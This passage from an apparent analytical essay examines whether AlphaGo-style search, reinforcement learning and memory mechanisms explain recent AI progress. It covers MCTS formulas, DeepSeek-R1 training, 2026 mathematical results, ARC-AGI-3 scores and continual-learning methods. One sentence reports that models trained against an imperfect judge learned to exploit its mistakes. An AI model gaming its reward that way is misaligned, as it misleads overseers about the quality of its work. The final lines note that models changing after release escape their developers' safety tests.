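In *Agents, AGI & The Next Big Scientific Breakthrough*, an April 2026 interview with the start-up investor Y Combinator, Hassabis still listed long-term reasoning as unsolved, but he also described the "thinking modes" of leading models as aspects of AlphaGo "coming back now". If AlphaGo's legacy includes anything that makes a model think for longer, the founders could hardly have been wrong, so testing their claim requires knowing what AlphaGo and its successors did.

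### How AlphaGo's successors plan

These programs use Monte Carlo tree search. Anthony, Tian and Barber describe the general method in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017): a program simulates many continuations of a game, explores the promising ones further, and finally plays the move it has explored most. DeepMind's contribution was to guide the search with a neural network and then train the network on what the search found. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, set out the version called AlphaZero, which works like this:

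1. Starting from the current position, the program follows a line of moves it has already examined until it reaches a new position.
2. The network estimates how promising each possible next move is, and how the game is likely to end from there.
3. The program adds the position to its tree and uses the estimate to update the average value of every move that led to it.
4. After many such simulations, it chooses a move according to how often it tried each one.
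5. After the game, training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its value estimates come closer to the actual result.

The last step keeps the program improving. The search corrects the network's first guess, the network learns the correction, and the next search starts from a better guess.

In the first step, the program has to divide its effort between moves that look good and moves it has hardly tried. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give the rule with its constants. The program picks the move a with the highest score:

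score(a) = Q(a) + P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a)) × [1.25 + ln((N + 19,653) / 19,652)]

Q(a) is the average value found so far after move a, and P(a) is the probability the network gave that move. N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, and n(a) is how many of them tried a. The second part of the score is an exploration bonus, which is large for moves with a high P(a), grows slowly as the search goes on, and shrinks each time the program tries the move.

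Suppose there are two moves, A and B. The network gives A a probability of 95% and B 5%, but A leads to a position worth 0.5 and B to one worth 0.7. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume every simulation returns exactly those values and an untried move counts as 0.

| Simulations | Tries of A | Tries of B |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 98 | 0 |
| 99 | 98 | 1 |
| 196 | 98 | 98 |
| 800 | About 170 | About 630 |

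B's bonus takes 98 simulations to outweigh A's known value. Once the program has tried B and found it better, it spends most of its simulations on B, and after 800 simulations it plays B, even though the network had given that move a very low rating.

### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, the first program in this series, played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in Seoul. In the second game, AlphaGo placed move 37 on the fifth line from the edge, where strong players rarely play so early. Commentators at first suspected a mistake. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply, and lost both the game and the match. Silver later said AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing that move at about one in 10,000.

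Legg told Patel that the move did not come from the human games in AlphaGo's training data. He said the program identified it as unlikely but plausible, then found through search that it was very good. His description is fair but omits that AlphaGo had learned to evaluate positions from millions of games against itself. Without that learned evaluation, the search could not have reliably shown that the move was good.

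The network's first guess also limits what a search can find. If the network gave B odds of one in 10,000, the program in the example above would need nearly a million simulations before it tried B once. AlphaGo used different settings, so that number doesn't apply to Move 37, but this kind of search will tend to miss any idea that its network rates as extremely unlikely.

Hassabis told Y Combinator that he had been waiting for a moment like Move 37 before starting on science. He said work on AlphaFold, the protein-structure program, began practically the day the team got back from Seoul. But he also called Move 37 insufficient, and wants a system that could invent Go from a description of what makes a great game.

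### From known rules to a learned model

AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) without human games, using the same algorithm but a separately trained network for each. In 100 games of chess against Stockfish, a leading conventional program, it won 28 and drew 72. According to Silver and colleagues, it examined 80,000 positions a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so its network made up for a search nearly 900 times slower. *Learning to Play* calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a game player could be both general and strong.

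AlphaZero still needed the rules to simulate a move. This is a serious limitation outside games, since nobody can give a program the rules for running a business. MuZero, described by Schrittwieser and colleagues, learned its own model instead. One part turns what the program observes into an internal state, another predicts the next state and reward after an action, and a third predicts good moves and the eventual outcome. The internal state does not have to resemble the screen or board as long as it leads to accurate predictions.

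MuZero matched AlphaZero at all three board games and set new records on Atari. But search helped it much less on Atari than in Go. In Go it kept improving with searches up to a hundred times longer than it had used in training, whereas on Atari it stopped improving at around 100 simulations per move, perhaps because its model of the Atari games was less accurate.

By the end of training, MuZero also played Atari well with a single simulation, following its network's first choice. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the network had internalised the benefits of search. Search still mattered during training. On Ms. Pac-Man, a version that learned without search, using DQN's Q-learning method, improved more slowly and ended with a much lower score. So a program can plan while it learns and then act well with little explicit planning. This makes it harder to say whether a language model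 that reasons fluently has search "in the process".

### What language-model developers did instead

OpenAI released o1, the first of the models now called reasoning models, in September 2024 but did not publish its training method. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its own four months later. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started with a pretrained model of 671 billion parameters and trained it by reinforcement learning alone, without showing it examples of good reasoning. They called the result R1-Zero. For each question, they did the following:

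1. The model wrote 16 attempts, each with its reasoning first and its answer at the end.
2. A program rewarded correct answers, by comparing them with the known solution or by running the model's code on test cases. It also rewarded attempts that followed the required format.
3. The program compared each attempt with the other 15, using the formula advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation.
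4. Training made the words in above-average attempts more probable and those in below-average attempts less probable.

Ignoring the format reward, suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

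R1-Zero's score on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also learned to write more before answering, check its work, and drop failing approaches to try others. At one stage it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often. Nobody had programmed these habits, which spread because attempts containing them were more often correct.

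Part of the gain came from using more computation at the time of answering. The finished R1 model solved 61.8% of problems from 2024 competitions and wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem. It used fewer than 7,000 on the simpler problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no such training, solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens. Running GPT-4o more often did not close the gap. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised its AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4%, because each attempt started afresh and could not correct mistakes in the others.

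Developers also gave models tools. An agent writes a command, an ordinary program runs it, and the output is added to the text the model continues from. The agent has less need for a learned model like MuZero's, because it can run code and see what happens instead of predicting the result. This works well when actions are quick and easy to undo. Hassabis's case for world models is strongest when they are not, as with a robot carrying something breakable.

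### Tree search over text

DeepSeek tried AlphaGo's method too. Guo and colleagues broke answers into smaller steps, used a value network to guide a tree search over them, and trained both the language model and the value network on the results. Searching while answering helped, but they could not get the model to keep improving through repeated rounds of search and training. Text offers far more possible continuations than a board game does, and when they limited how many the search could explore, it got stuck on mediocre solutions. They also found it very hard to train a network to judge a half-finished argument. They added that these results did not prove the approach could not work.

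A language model has far more possible continuations to choose from than a Go player. A Go player typically has about 250 legal moves, so there are around four billion ways to play the next four moves. A language model chooses from roughly 100,000 tokens, so there are about 10^20 ways to write the next four tokens, which may not be enough to finish a sentence.

Other researchers had the same problem. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that a tree for one mathematics problem used up to 20 million tokens, costing about $100, and that the search often backtracked from steps it had rated highly. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) found that tree search often needed dozens of times as many tokens as simpler methods, because many branches only help estimate which others are worth following. Changing the size of a step creates other problems. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024)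 explains that treating each token as a move keeps each choice small but makes the tree very deep. *DeepSearch* (2025), which put tree search back into the training of reasoning models, settled on steps of 256 tokens. Longer steps left the search with too few branches, and shorter ones made the computer spend much of its time reprocessing earlier text.

DeepMind had more success with tree search when it applied the method to formal mathematical proofs. Its AlphaProof program writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. AlphaProof combined a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's learning algorithm. In July 2024, it and a geometry program together solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three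 days.

A year later an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a language model that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel, solved five of the six problems and reached the gold-medal standard. It worked in ordinary language within the contest's four and a half hours. OpenAI got the same score with its own reasoning model. So within DeepMind, a method much closer to DeepSeek's had outperformed the direct descendant of AlphaZero on this test.

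| System | What it explores | What supplies the reward or check | Separate tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Moves | Rules of the game | Yes |
| AlphaProof | Steps of a formal proof | Lean | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Written reasoning | Known answers and test cases, during training | No |
| Gemini Deep Think | Parallel lines of written reasoning | Reinforcement learning in training; human markers at the Olympiad | None reported |

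DeepMind still uses explicit search. In January 2026 Hassabis told Kantrowitz that he was very interested in hybrid systems, and gave AlphaEvolve as an example of work on discovering new knowledge. AlphaEvolve uses language models to modify computer programs, scores the results automatically, and selects the best from a population of candidates to build on. This is search in the sense Legg meant. In 2025 it found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969.

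### The results of 2026

Legg's prediction faced a much harder test in November 2026. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude for about six weeks, proved the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, and the organisations behind Lean and its mathematics library confirmed it a day later. Three days after the release, Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved that two classes of algebraic problem, VP and VNP, are different, settling a conjecture from 1979.

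Legg had contrasted creative problem-solving with "just a blending of existing things". Claude had no existing proof of the Riemann hypothesis to imitate. It may have combined known techniques in a new way, as most human proofs do. Language models have now gone beyond their training data on any reasonable reading of Legg's words.

Whether they did so without "powerful search" depends on what counts as search. Writing 17 million lines of Lean requires running the checker repeatedly and fixing what fails, and a model that tries one approach, abandons it and tries another is examining possibilities before choosing. Guo and colleagues themselves describe what they trained as "in-context search abilities". Legg was right if search includes all of this. But if it means a separate algorithm that builds a tree and scores its branches, as in his AlphaGo example, the success of R1 and Deep Think is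 strong evidence against him.

The proofs are weaker evidence about long-range planning, because people still chose the problems and often supplied an initial strategy. A proof spread over some 175,000 files needs extensive organisation, but Alpöge was involved throughout, so it is unclear from the proof how much of the plan was Claude's.

Tests of agents measure this more directly. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then finds the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. The best model managed about an hour in early 2025. In February 2026 METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours, with a wide range of 6 to 98 hours because the test contained few tasks that long. Progress has since sped up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's November estimate that Anthropic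 was advancing at about twice its historical rate.

A day or two of programming requires an agent to break the job into parts and keep track of them, so the "hierarchical planning" that Hassabis said was missing now exists to a useful extent. His example spanned ten years, far longer than any task METR measures. METR's tasks also have clear goals and checkable results, unlike choosing a degree. If the length of task an agent can handle doubled every four months, it would still take about three and a half years to go from 14.5 hours to ten years of full-time work.

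### Which part of the claim held up?

The founders were most clearly right about learning from reward. In 2023, developers used reinforcement learning mainly to make language models helpful and polite. They now use it to train the models to reason, much as DeepMind used it to train programs to play games.

Legg's view that models lacked deliberation has held up nearly as well. He complained that they gave the first answer they produced, and they improved greatly once they began reasoning before answering. But he had little to do with how this change came about. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, and such models reason in ordinary written language, which DeepMind's founders had once treated as a poor foundation for intelligence.

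Explicit tree search has the weakest record. It remains valuable where a computer can check each step with little computation, as in games and formal proofs, but general-purpose models made their largest gains in reasoning without it. Still, Hassabis told Y Combinator that DeepMind was looking again at Monte Carlo tree search for its current models, and that he expected ideas from AlphaGo and AlphaZero to produce many of the next few years' advances.

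Hassabis's Einstein Test requires original ideas, and that condition has also not been met. In January 2026 he told Kantrowitz that coming up with a breakthrough conjecture was much harder than solving one, however many open problems AI systems solved. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) reports that he kept this condition in October and regarded high scores on standard tests as optimisation for narrow tasks. The Riemann proof does not meet the condition, because it answers a question that Bernhard Riemann asked. Hassabis already held the condition before the November proofs, so he did not invent it to explain them away. But it requires much more than the planning he said was missing, since few people who plan competently could have invented Go.

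### Experience or pretraining?

Silver and Richard Sutton make the most ambitious case for DeepMind's original approach in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, an essay from April 2025. They argue that learning from human data is reaching its limits, because the best data is running out and imitation alone cannot produce knowledge that no human has. They expect future agents to learn mostly from the consequences of their actions, over months or years instead of in short conversations, with rewards based on measurable results. An agent helping someone get fit, for example, might learn from their heart rate and sleep rather than from a rater's opinion of its advice.

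Silver and Sutton also doubt that human language is the best medium for thought. A machine that learned to reason by copying people from a few centuries ago would explain physics in Newton's terms, and would need to test its ideas against the world to get any further. Their main evidence is AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and then generated 100 million more.

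The mathematical results of 2026 fit the essay well, since a proof checker provides a reward that does not depend on human opinion. The rest of the essay's programme is harder to carry out. Guo and colleagues found no reliable automatic reward for tasks such as writing, and models trained for too long against an imperfect judge learned to exploit its mistakes. A goal such as getting fit is similarly difficult, because an agent rewarded once a month has very little to learn from.

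Others could reasonably argue that most of R1-Zero's ability came from pretraining. DeepSeek's model had been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens before reinforcement learning began, including a lot of mathematics and code and some answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero's attempts during reinforcement learning totaled at most about 210 billion tokens, or 1.4% of that, assuming every attempt ran to the maximum length. The same training did not meaningfully improve the AIME scores of two smaller models. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 47% on AIME after its own reinforcement learning, but 72.6% when it was instead trained to imitate R1's written reasoning.

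In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University reported that pretrained models, given enough attempts at each problem, could solve at least as many problems as versions trained further with reinforcement learning. On this view, reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to use abilities it already has. Researchers at Nvidia replied the next month that much longer reinforcement learning produced solutions the original model never found. The 2026 proofs favour Nvidia's view, although developers have also improved pretraining since then. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that all four sources of progress he counts (pretraining, reinforcement learning, computation during answering, and the software around agents) have kept working.

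The contributions of pretraining and reinforcement learning are hard to separate because reinforcement learning needs some success to start from. A model that solves a problem 15.6% of the time, R1-Zero's starting rate on AIME, has a 93% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 tries will fail all 16 attempts in about 624 groups out of 625, and learn nothing from those groups. DeepMind's first Pong program had the same problem. The founders were right that machines could learn to plan from reward, but outside games, a model first had to be trained on a vast amount of human writing before it could get any rewards to learn from.

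## Was memory a missing piece, and has it been supplied?

Legg left memory out of the design he sketched in 2009, but by October 2023 it was one of the first gaps he named in language models. He told Patel that a model's context window, the text it can take into account at one time, is like working memory in people, and that its weights, which training adjusts slowly, are like the connections in the cortex. A model can use a fact in its context window at once, and it learns general patterns over trillions of tokens of training. People have a third system, which depends on the hippocampus and lets them hear a name once and remember it the next day. Legg said that language models didn't really have this episodic memory, and that developers were lengthening context windows to compensate.

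Patel asked whether scaling would solve the problem or it needed a specific remedy. Legg expected the remedy to be "architectural in nature". He said that learning one fact quickly and learning deep patterns over a lifetime are different problems, in tension with each other, which is probably why the brain handles them separately. He saw no big obstacle to building something similar.

### What the founders have said since

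Legg still considered the problem unsolved in December 2025. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he said that AI systems were not very good at continual learning, which means acquiring skills over a long period. He compared this to starting a new job, where people aren't expected to know everything when they arrive but have to learn it. He suggested that a system might first put new information into a retrieval store, "episodic memory, if you like", and later train it back into the underlying model.

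In January 2026 Hassabis told Kantrowitz that continual learning "has not been cracked yet". In April he told Y Combinator that AGI would require continual learning and some aspects of memory, among other things. He put the odds at about 50-50 that incremental improvements to existing methods would be enough, without one or two big new ideas. He agreed with his interviewer that developers were relying on "duct tape", because they put everything into the context window, including things that are unimportant or wrong. Even with a perfect memory of tens of millions of tokens, a system would still have to find the part that matters for the decision it is making.

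Hassabis also pointed out that a million tokens hold only about 20 minutes of live video. At that rate, sixteen waking hours would take 48 million tokens, and a month would take about 1.4 billion. An assistant meant to know what happened in someone's life last month therefore cannot simply keep all the video in its context window.

In October, Hassabis brought his forecast forward to 2028 or 2029, but 24matins, citing his April remarks, still listed continual learning and memory among the obstacles to AGI.

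### Why the brain separates fast and slow learning

The best-known evidence that the brain has separate memory systems comes from one patient, Henry Molaison. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus from both sides of his brain to treat his epilepsy. Molaison could still hold a conversation and remember his childhood, but he forgot new events within minutes. He could still learn some skills, and over three days he got better at tracing a star in a mirror, without remembering that he had practised.

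In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly explained why a brain might be built this way. DeepMind later linked their theory, called complementary learning systems, to experience replay. The theory starts from a weakness of neural networks, which is that learning something new can damage what they already know. This happens because a network stores many facts in the same connections. Those shared connections also help it generalise, because what it learns about robins affects what it expects of sparrows. When the researchers taught a network about penguins alone, it began making mistakes about other animals. It learned more slowly but kept its old knowledge when they mixed the penguins with examples it had already seen.

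To see how this happens, suppose a network with only two weights has learned task A with both weights at 1. Task A depends heavily on the first weight and hardly at all on the second. Task B requires the weights to add up to 4. Ordinary training raises both weights equally until they reach 2, which solves task B but doubles the weight that task A relies on. Because the training for task B doesn't measure performance on task A, it does nothing to prevent the damage. Researchers call this kind of damage catastrophic forgetting.

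In the theory, besides supporting replay, the hippocampus records each event in a small, distinct set of cells, so that similar events interfere less. In 2016 Hassabis, his DeepMind colleague Dharshan Kumaran and McClelland updated the theory, noting that the cortex can learn quickly when new information fits existing knowledge. If the same is true of artificial networks, the tension Legg described may be less severe for a model that has already learned a great deal.

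### DeepMind's two early answers

DeepMind worked on both halves of the problem before language models became dominant. The Differentiable Neural Computer, which Alex Graves and colleagues published in *Nature* in October 2016, gave a network a separate memory, a table of numbers whose rows it could write, erase and read at each step. The network could find a row by its content, follow the order in which it had written the rows, or look for free space.

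To search its memory by content, the network produced a list of numbers describing the content to find, and the system compared this list with every row. Each row's share of the reading was proportional to exp(β × similarity), where β set how selective the search was. If β is 5 and three rows have similarities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, they get 97%, 2% and 1% of the reading. Because the shares change smoothly, training could adjust how the network used its memory just as it adjusted everything else.

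In one test, the network read a list of connections in a random graph and then had to follow a route through it. It reached 98.8% accuracy on the last lesson, while the best ordinary recurrent network averaged 37% on the first. After training, it could also read a description of the London Underground map and answer questions about routes. Graves and colleagues compared the design with the hippocampus, which also stores things after a single exposure. But the network started each new problem with an empty memory, so it worked more like a notepad than a record of past events.

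The transformer, which appeared eight months later, made most of this machinery unnecessary. It keeps an entry for every token in its context window and finds the relevant ones by comparing content in much the same way. It doesn't have to learn where to write or what to erase, and it can train on all the words of a passage at once, whereas the Differentiable Neural Computer had to process them one at a time. Language models therefore use the content search but have no memory that they can edit.

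DeepMind's second answer tried to protect what the weights already held. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues published elastic weight consolidation, the method based on how the brain stabilises its synapses. When the network learns task B after task A, training minimises this loss:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

L_B is the ordinary loss on task B. θᵢ is the current value of a weight, and θ*ᵢ is its value at the end of task A. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, estimates how much the network's answers on task A would change if that weight moved. λ sets how strongly to protect the old task. The second term pulls each weight back towards its old value, like a spring that is stiffer for weights that matter more to task A.

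In the two-weight example, let F be 10 for the first weight and 0.1 for the second, let λ be 2, and let the loss on task B be the squared distance of the sum from 4. Training now ends with the weights at about 1.02 and 2.80. Their sum is 3.82, so the network does slightly worse on task B. But the estimated damage to task A, which is half of F times the squared change in each weight, added over both weights, falls from 5.05 to 0.16.

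Kirkpatrick and colleagues used the method to train one network on ten Atari games in succession. The network kept much more of its skill than one trained in the ordinary way, though it did not match ten separate networks. Later tests were harder. In one, Gido van de Ven and Andreas Tolias trained networks on the ten handwritten digits two at a time, then tested whether they could tell all ten apart. Elastic weight consolidation scored about 20%, the same as a network that recognizes only the last two digits it learned. Methods that replayed old examples, or imitations of them, scored above 90%.

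This was a better result for complementary learning systems theory than for DeepMind's method. Replay has also worked for language models. In 2022 Thomas Scialom and colleagues taught a language model eight new tasks in succession, and it kept its earlier abilities when they mixed in just 1% of the earlier training data. But a model in daily use doesn't learn a tidy series of tasks, so someone or something still has to decide which parts of millions of conversations are true and worth learning.

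### What today's systems use

Most systems in use leave the weights unchanged and manage what goes into the context window. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens in 2020, and Hassabis now talks of windows of one to ten million tokens. A standard transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

Retrieval keeps information outside the model. A program converts each stored passage into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, does the same with the user's question, and inserts the passages closest in meaning to the question into the context window. In 2021, DeepMind built a model called RETRO that used a version of this method. It searched a database of two trillion tokens as it wrote, and predicted text about as well as GPT-3 with a twenty-fifth of the parameters. Retrieval works well when the answer is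 in a single passage, but less well when it depends on a pattern across hundreds of conversations, none of which looks relevant by itself.

Agents also write notes for themselves. A coding agent can read a file about a project at the start of each session and add to it as it works. When a conversation grows too long, the system can replace the older part with a summary, which is called compaction. These methods take little computing power, and people can read and correct the notes, but anything the agent leaves out is lost.

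Researchers at Google have tried designs that come closer to the architectural remedy Legg expected. Titans, which Ali Behrouz and colleagues described at the end of 2024, adds a small memory network whose weights keep changing while the model reads. For each token, the memory gets a key k and a value v and measures its error, ‖M(k) − v‖². It then updates itself in two steps:

Sₜ = ηₜ Sₜ₋₁ − θₜ × (gradient of the error)

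Mₜ = (1 − αₜ) Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

The gradient is large when the memory predicted badly, so surprising information changes the memory most. η carries some of the recent surprise forward, θ sets the size of the correction, and α gradually erases what the memory has stored. The model learns how to set all three during training.

In one test, models had to find a short item hidden in a text of 16,000 tokens. The best version of Titans succeeded about 98% of the time, compared with 5% for Mamba2, an earlier design that also compresses earlier text into a fixed amount of memory. But the largest Titans model had only 760 million parameters, and the tests covered memory within a single text. Other researchers rebuilt Titans in 2025 and found that it did not always beat established designs, although its memory network consistently helped.

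Nested Learning, by an overlapping group at Google, followed in November 2025. Behrouz and colleagues compared language models to patients who cannot form new memories, which is almost exactly Legg's complaint. Their model, Hope, has several blocks of weights that update at different rates, the fastest every few tokens and the slowest after much longer stretches, so it has no sharp division between working memory and permanent knowledge. With 1.3 billion parameters, Hope averaged 57.2% on a set of language and common-sense tests, against 56.8% for Titans and 52.3% for a standard transformer.

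Those tests mostly measure general ability, so they provide little evidence about whether Hope would learn a job over several months. Hope was also about a fiftieth the size of Chinchilla, and DeepSeek's experience with tree search shows that a good idea can fail at full scale.

| Method | Where new information goes | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Longer context | The context window | Until the conversation ends or overflows |
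| Retrieval | A database outside the model | Until someone deletes it |
| Notes and compaction | Text the model has written | As long as the system keeps the text |
| Titans | The weights of a small memory network | One text, in the published tests |
| Hope | Several blocks of weights | Longer in the slower blocks |

### ARC-AGI-3 as a test of memory

The clearest measurement of what memory adds came in September 2026 from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based video games. The games come without instructions, so the player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by experiment. The score depends on how few actions a player needs compared with people. Earlier models could hardly play the games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

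OpenAI suspected that the test software was partly responsible. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that the software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model had access to its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

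ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, then tested the next model with both setups. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard setup lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The alternative also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning kept, with compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
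| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. At the same setting, keeping Astra's reasoning raised its score by 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort. With its reasoning kept, Astra did almost equally well however much it thought, and at maximum effort it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Astra probably used much of its extra thinking in the standard setup to recover what it had already worked out.

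The model in the bottom row had reasoning switched off, so it should have had little private reasoning to preserve, yet its score rose by more than 60 points. Much of that gain must come from compaction or some other difference in how the two setups handle the conversation. The experiment therefore shows that the setup as a whole affects the score, but it doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the reasoning.

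Memory also accounted for only part of the improvement between models. Astra scored 62.7% with notes alone, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with its reasoning kept. The comparison is rough because Sol's figure comes from the public games and Astra's from a partly private set, but Astra seems to have been much better at using the memory it had. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote unusually precise notes, in a kind of algebraic shorthand, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves should come next.

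ARC Prize argues that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with notes alone. Testing with notes alone is useful for comparing models from different companies, but it is a poor way to compare models with people. People did not forget their thoughts after every move, so the higher score is fairer to compare with theirs.

Neither setup tests what Legg meant by episodic memory. Keeping a train of thought through one game uses working memory, and Astra's weights did not change during play. As the analyst firm Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* puts it, "the learning dies with the run." The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, so a player who understands them has little left to learn. ARC Prize itself says the result does not prove that Astra is AGI.

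### A score of zero

A test of long-term memory would have to let time pass, and *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) includes tasks that do. The paper defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities, based on research into human intelligence, and each counts for 10% of the total. For long-term memory storage, a system might have to name someone it met yesterday, recall an address from earlier in the day, or keep using a document format it learned that week.

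GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%, with gains in abilities such as mathematics and reasoning. Both scored zero for memory storage, the gap Legg had identified two years earlier.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not accept long contexts or retrieval as substitutes for memory. They call them "capability contortions", in which a system's strengths hide a weakness, and argue that long contexts take a lot of computation and fail on work that builds up over days or weeks. This decision greatly affects the score, and it means the zero describes the model more than the products built on it. ChatGPT could already save facts about its users and consult past conversations by the time GPT-5 came out, so a user might well have seen it remember an address.

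*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) repeats the finding of "no durable storage" but reanalyses the same scores, so it adds no independent evidence. It objects that an ordinary average lets strong abilities make up for missing ones. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together before taking a root, prevents this. GPT-5's scores of 100, 0, 25 and 50 on the four parts of working memory have an ordinary average of 43.8, but the geometric method gives 1.9. If general intelligence is only as good as its weakest part, the lack of storage is much more serious than a loss of ten points.

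No one seems to have published scores on the same test for the models people now use. In August 2026 the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. In September, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reported that several proposed dimensions of general intelligence had not been tested directly on Astra. So the best-known measurement of the gap is of a model more than a year old.

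Adam Khoja, one of the paper's co-authors, expected the gap to close fairly soon. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), he and Laura Hiscott of AI Frontiers wrote that ordinary research and engineering could probably fix every other weakness, but that continual learning needed a breakthrough, which they expected to be about as large as the first reasoning models and smaller than the transformer. Khoja gave a 50% chance of a publicly released model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028. Storage is worth ten points, so a model could not reach 95% without earning at least half of them. He later wrote that the latest models had made him more confident.

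### Notes or weights?

Some researchers think that better external memory will be enough. A model can read its notes in seconds, search millions of pages, and share what it writes with every other copy. People may need to build knowledge into their brains because they can keep so little in mind at once, and a machine that can hold a million tokens doesn't have that problem. In the interview that Khoja and Hiscott quote, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested training models to be especially good at learning from their context, but also mentioned updating their weights as they read.

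Patel is the best-known critic of this view. According to TBPN Digest's *Dwarkesh Patel* (2025), he compares working with a language model to teaching the saxophone by sending in a new child for each attempt, with written notes on what the last child did wrong, so that none of them would become a musician. His practical example is work on his own podcast, where a human assistant would improve over months but a model starts over every session.

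ARC-AGI-3's standard setup is fairly close to Patel's thought experiment, and Astra did much better in it than the children would, probably because it is possible to write down the rules of a simple game but not how to play the saxophone. Some other examples on Patel's side of the argument are weaker than his. *Continual Learning*, a blog post, describes a household robot that cannot remember which plants it watered last week, a problem that a list would solve.

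The disagreement is therefore largely about how much of a job people can put into words. A client's address, a deadline or the reason for an earlier decision can go in a file. Knowing which of a client's complaints to take seriously comes from experience that a worker may be unable to explain. Molaison lost the ability to remember events but could still improve with practice. A language model with good notes is almost his opposite, since it can look up what happened yesterday but is no more practised than before.

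Updating a model's weights as it is used would deal with this, and it already happens in one limited form. In September 2025 the coding tool Cursor described how it retrained the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, with a reward based on whether people accepted its suggestions. It could release a new version several times a day. One such model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them 28% more often. But Cursor was teaching one model a narrow skill from the reactions of all its users, with an unusually clear reward. An assistant that learns one person's job gets far fewer examples and seldom gets such quick feedback on whether it was right.

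Giving everyone a separate copy of a large model would be very expensive, but it may not be necessary. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a module such as a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that training can adjust while the main ones stay fixed. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a typical adapter might have about 65,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Even with adapters, a mistaken belief stored in weights is much harder to remove than a mistaken note, which a user can delete. And if a model keeps changing after release, the developer's safety tests apply to a version nobody uses any more.

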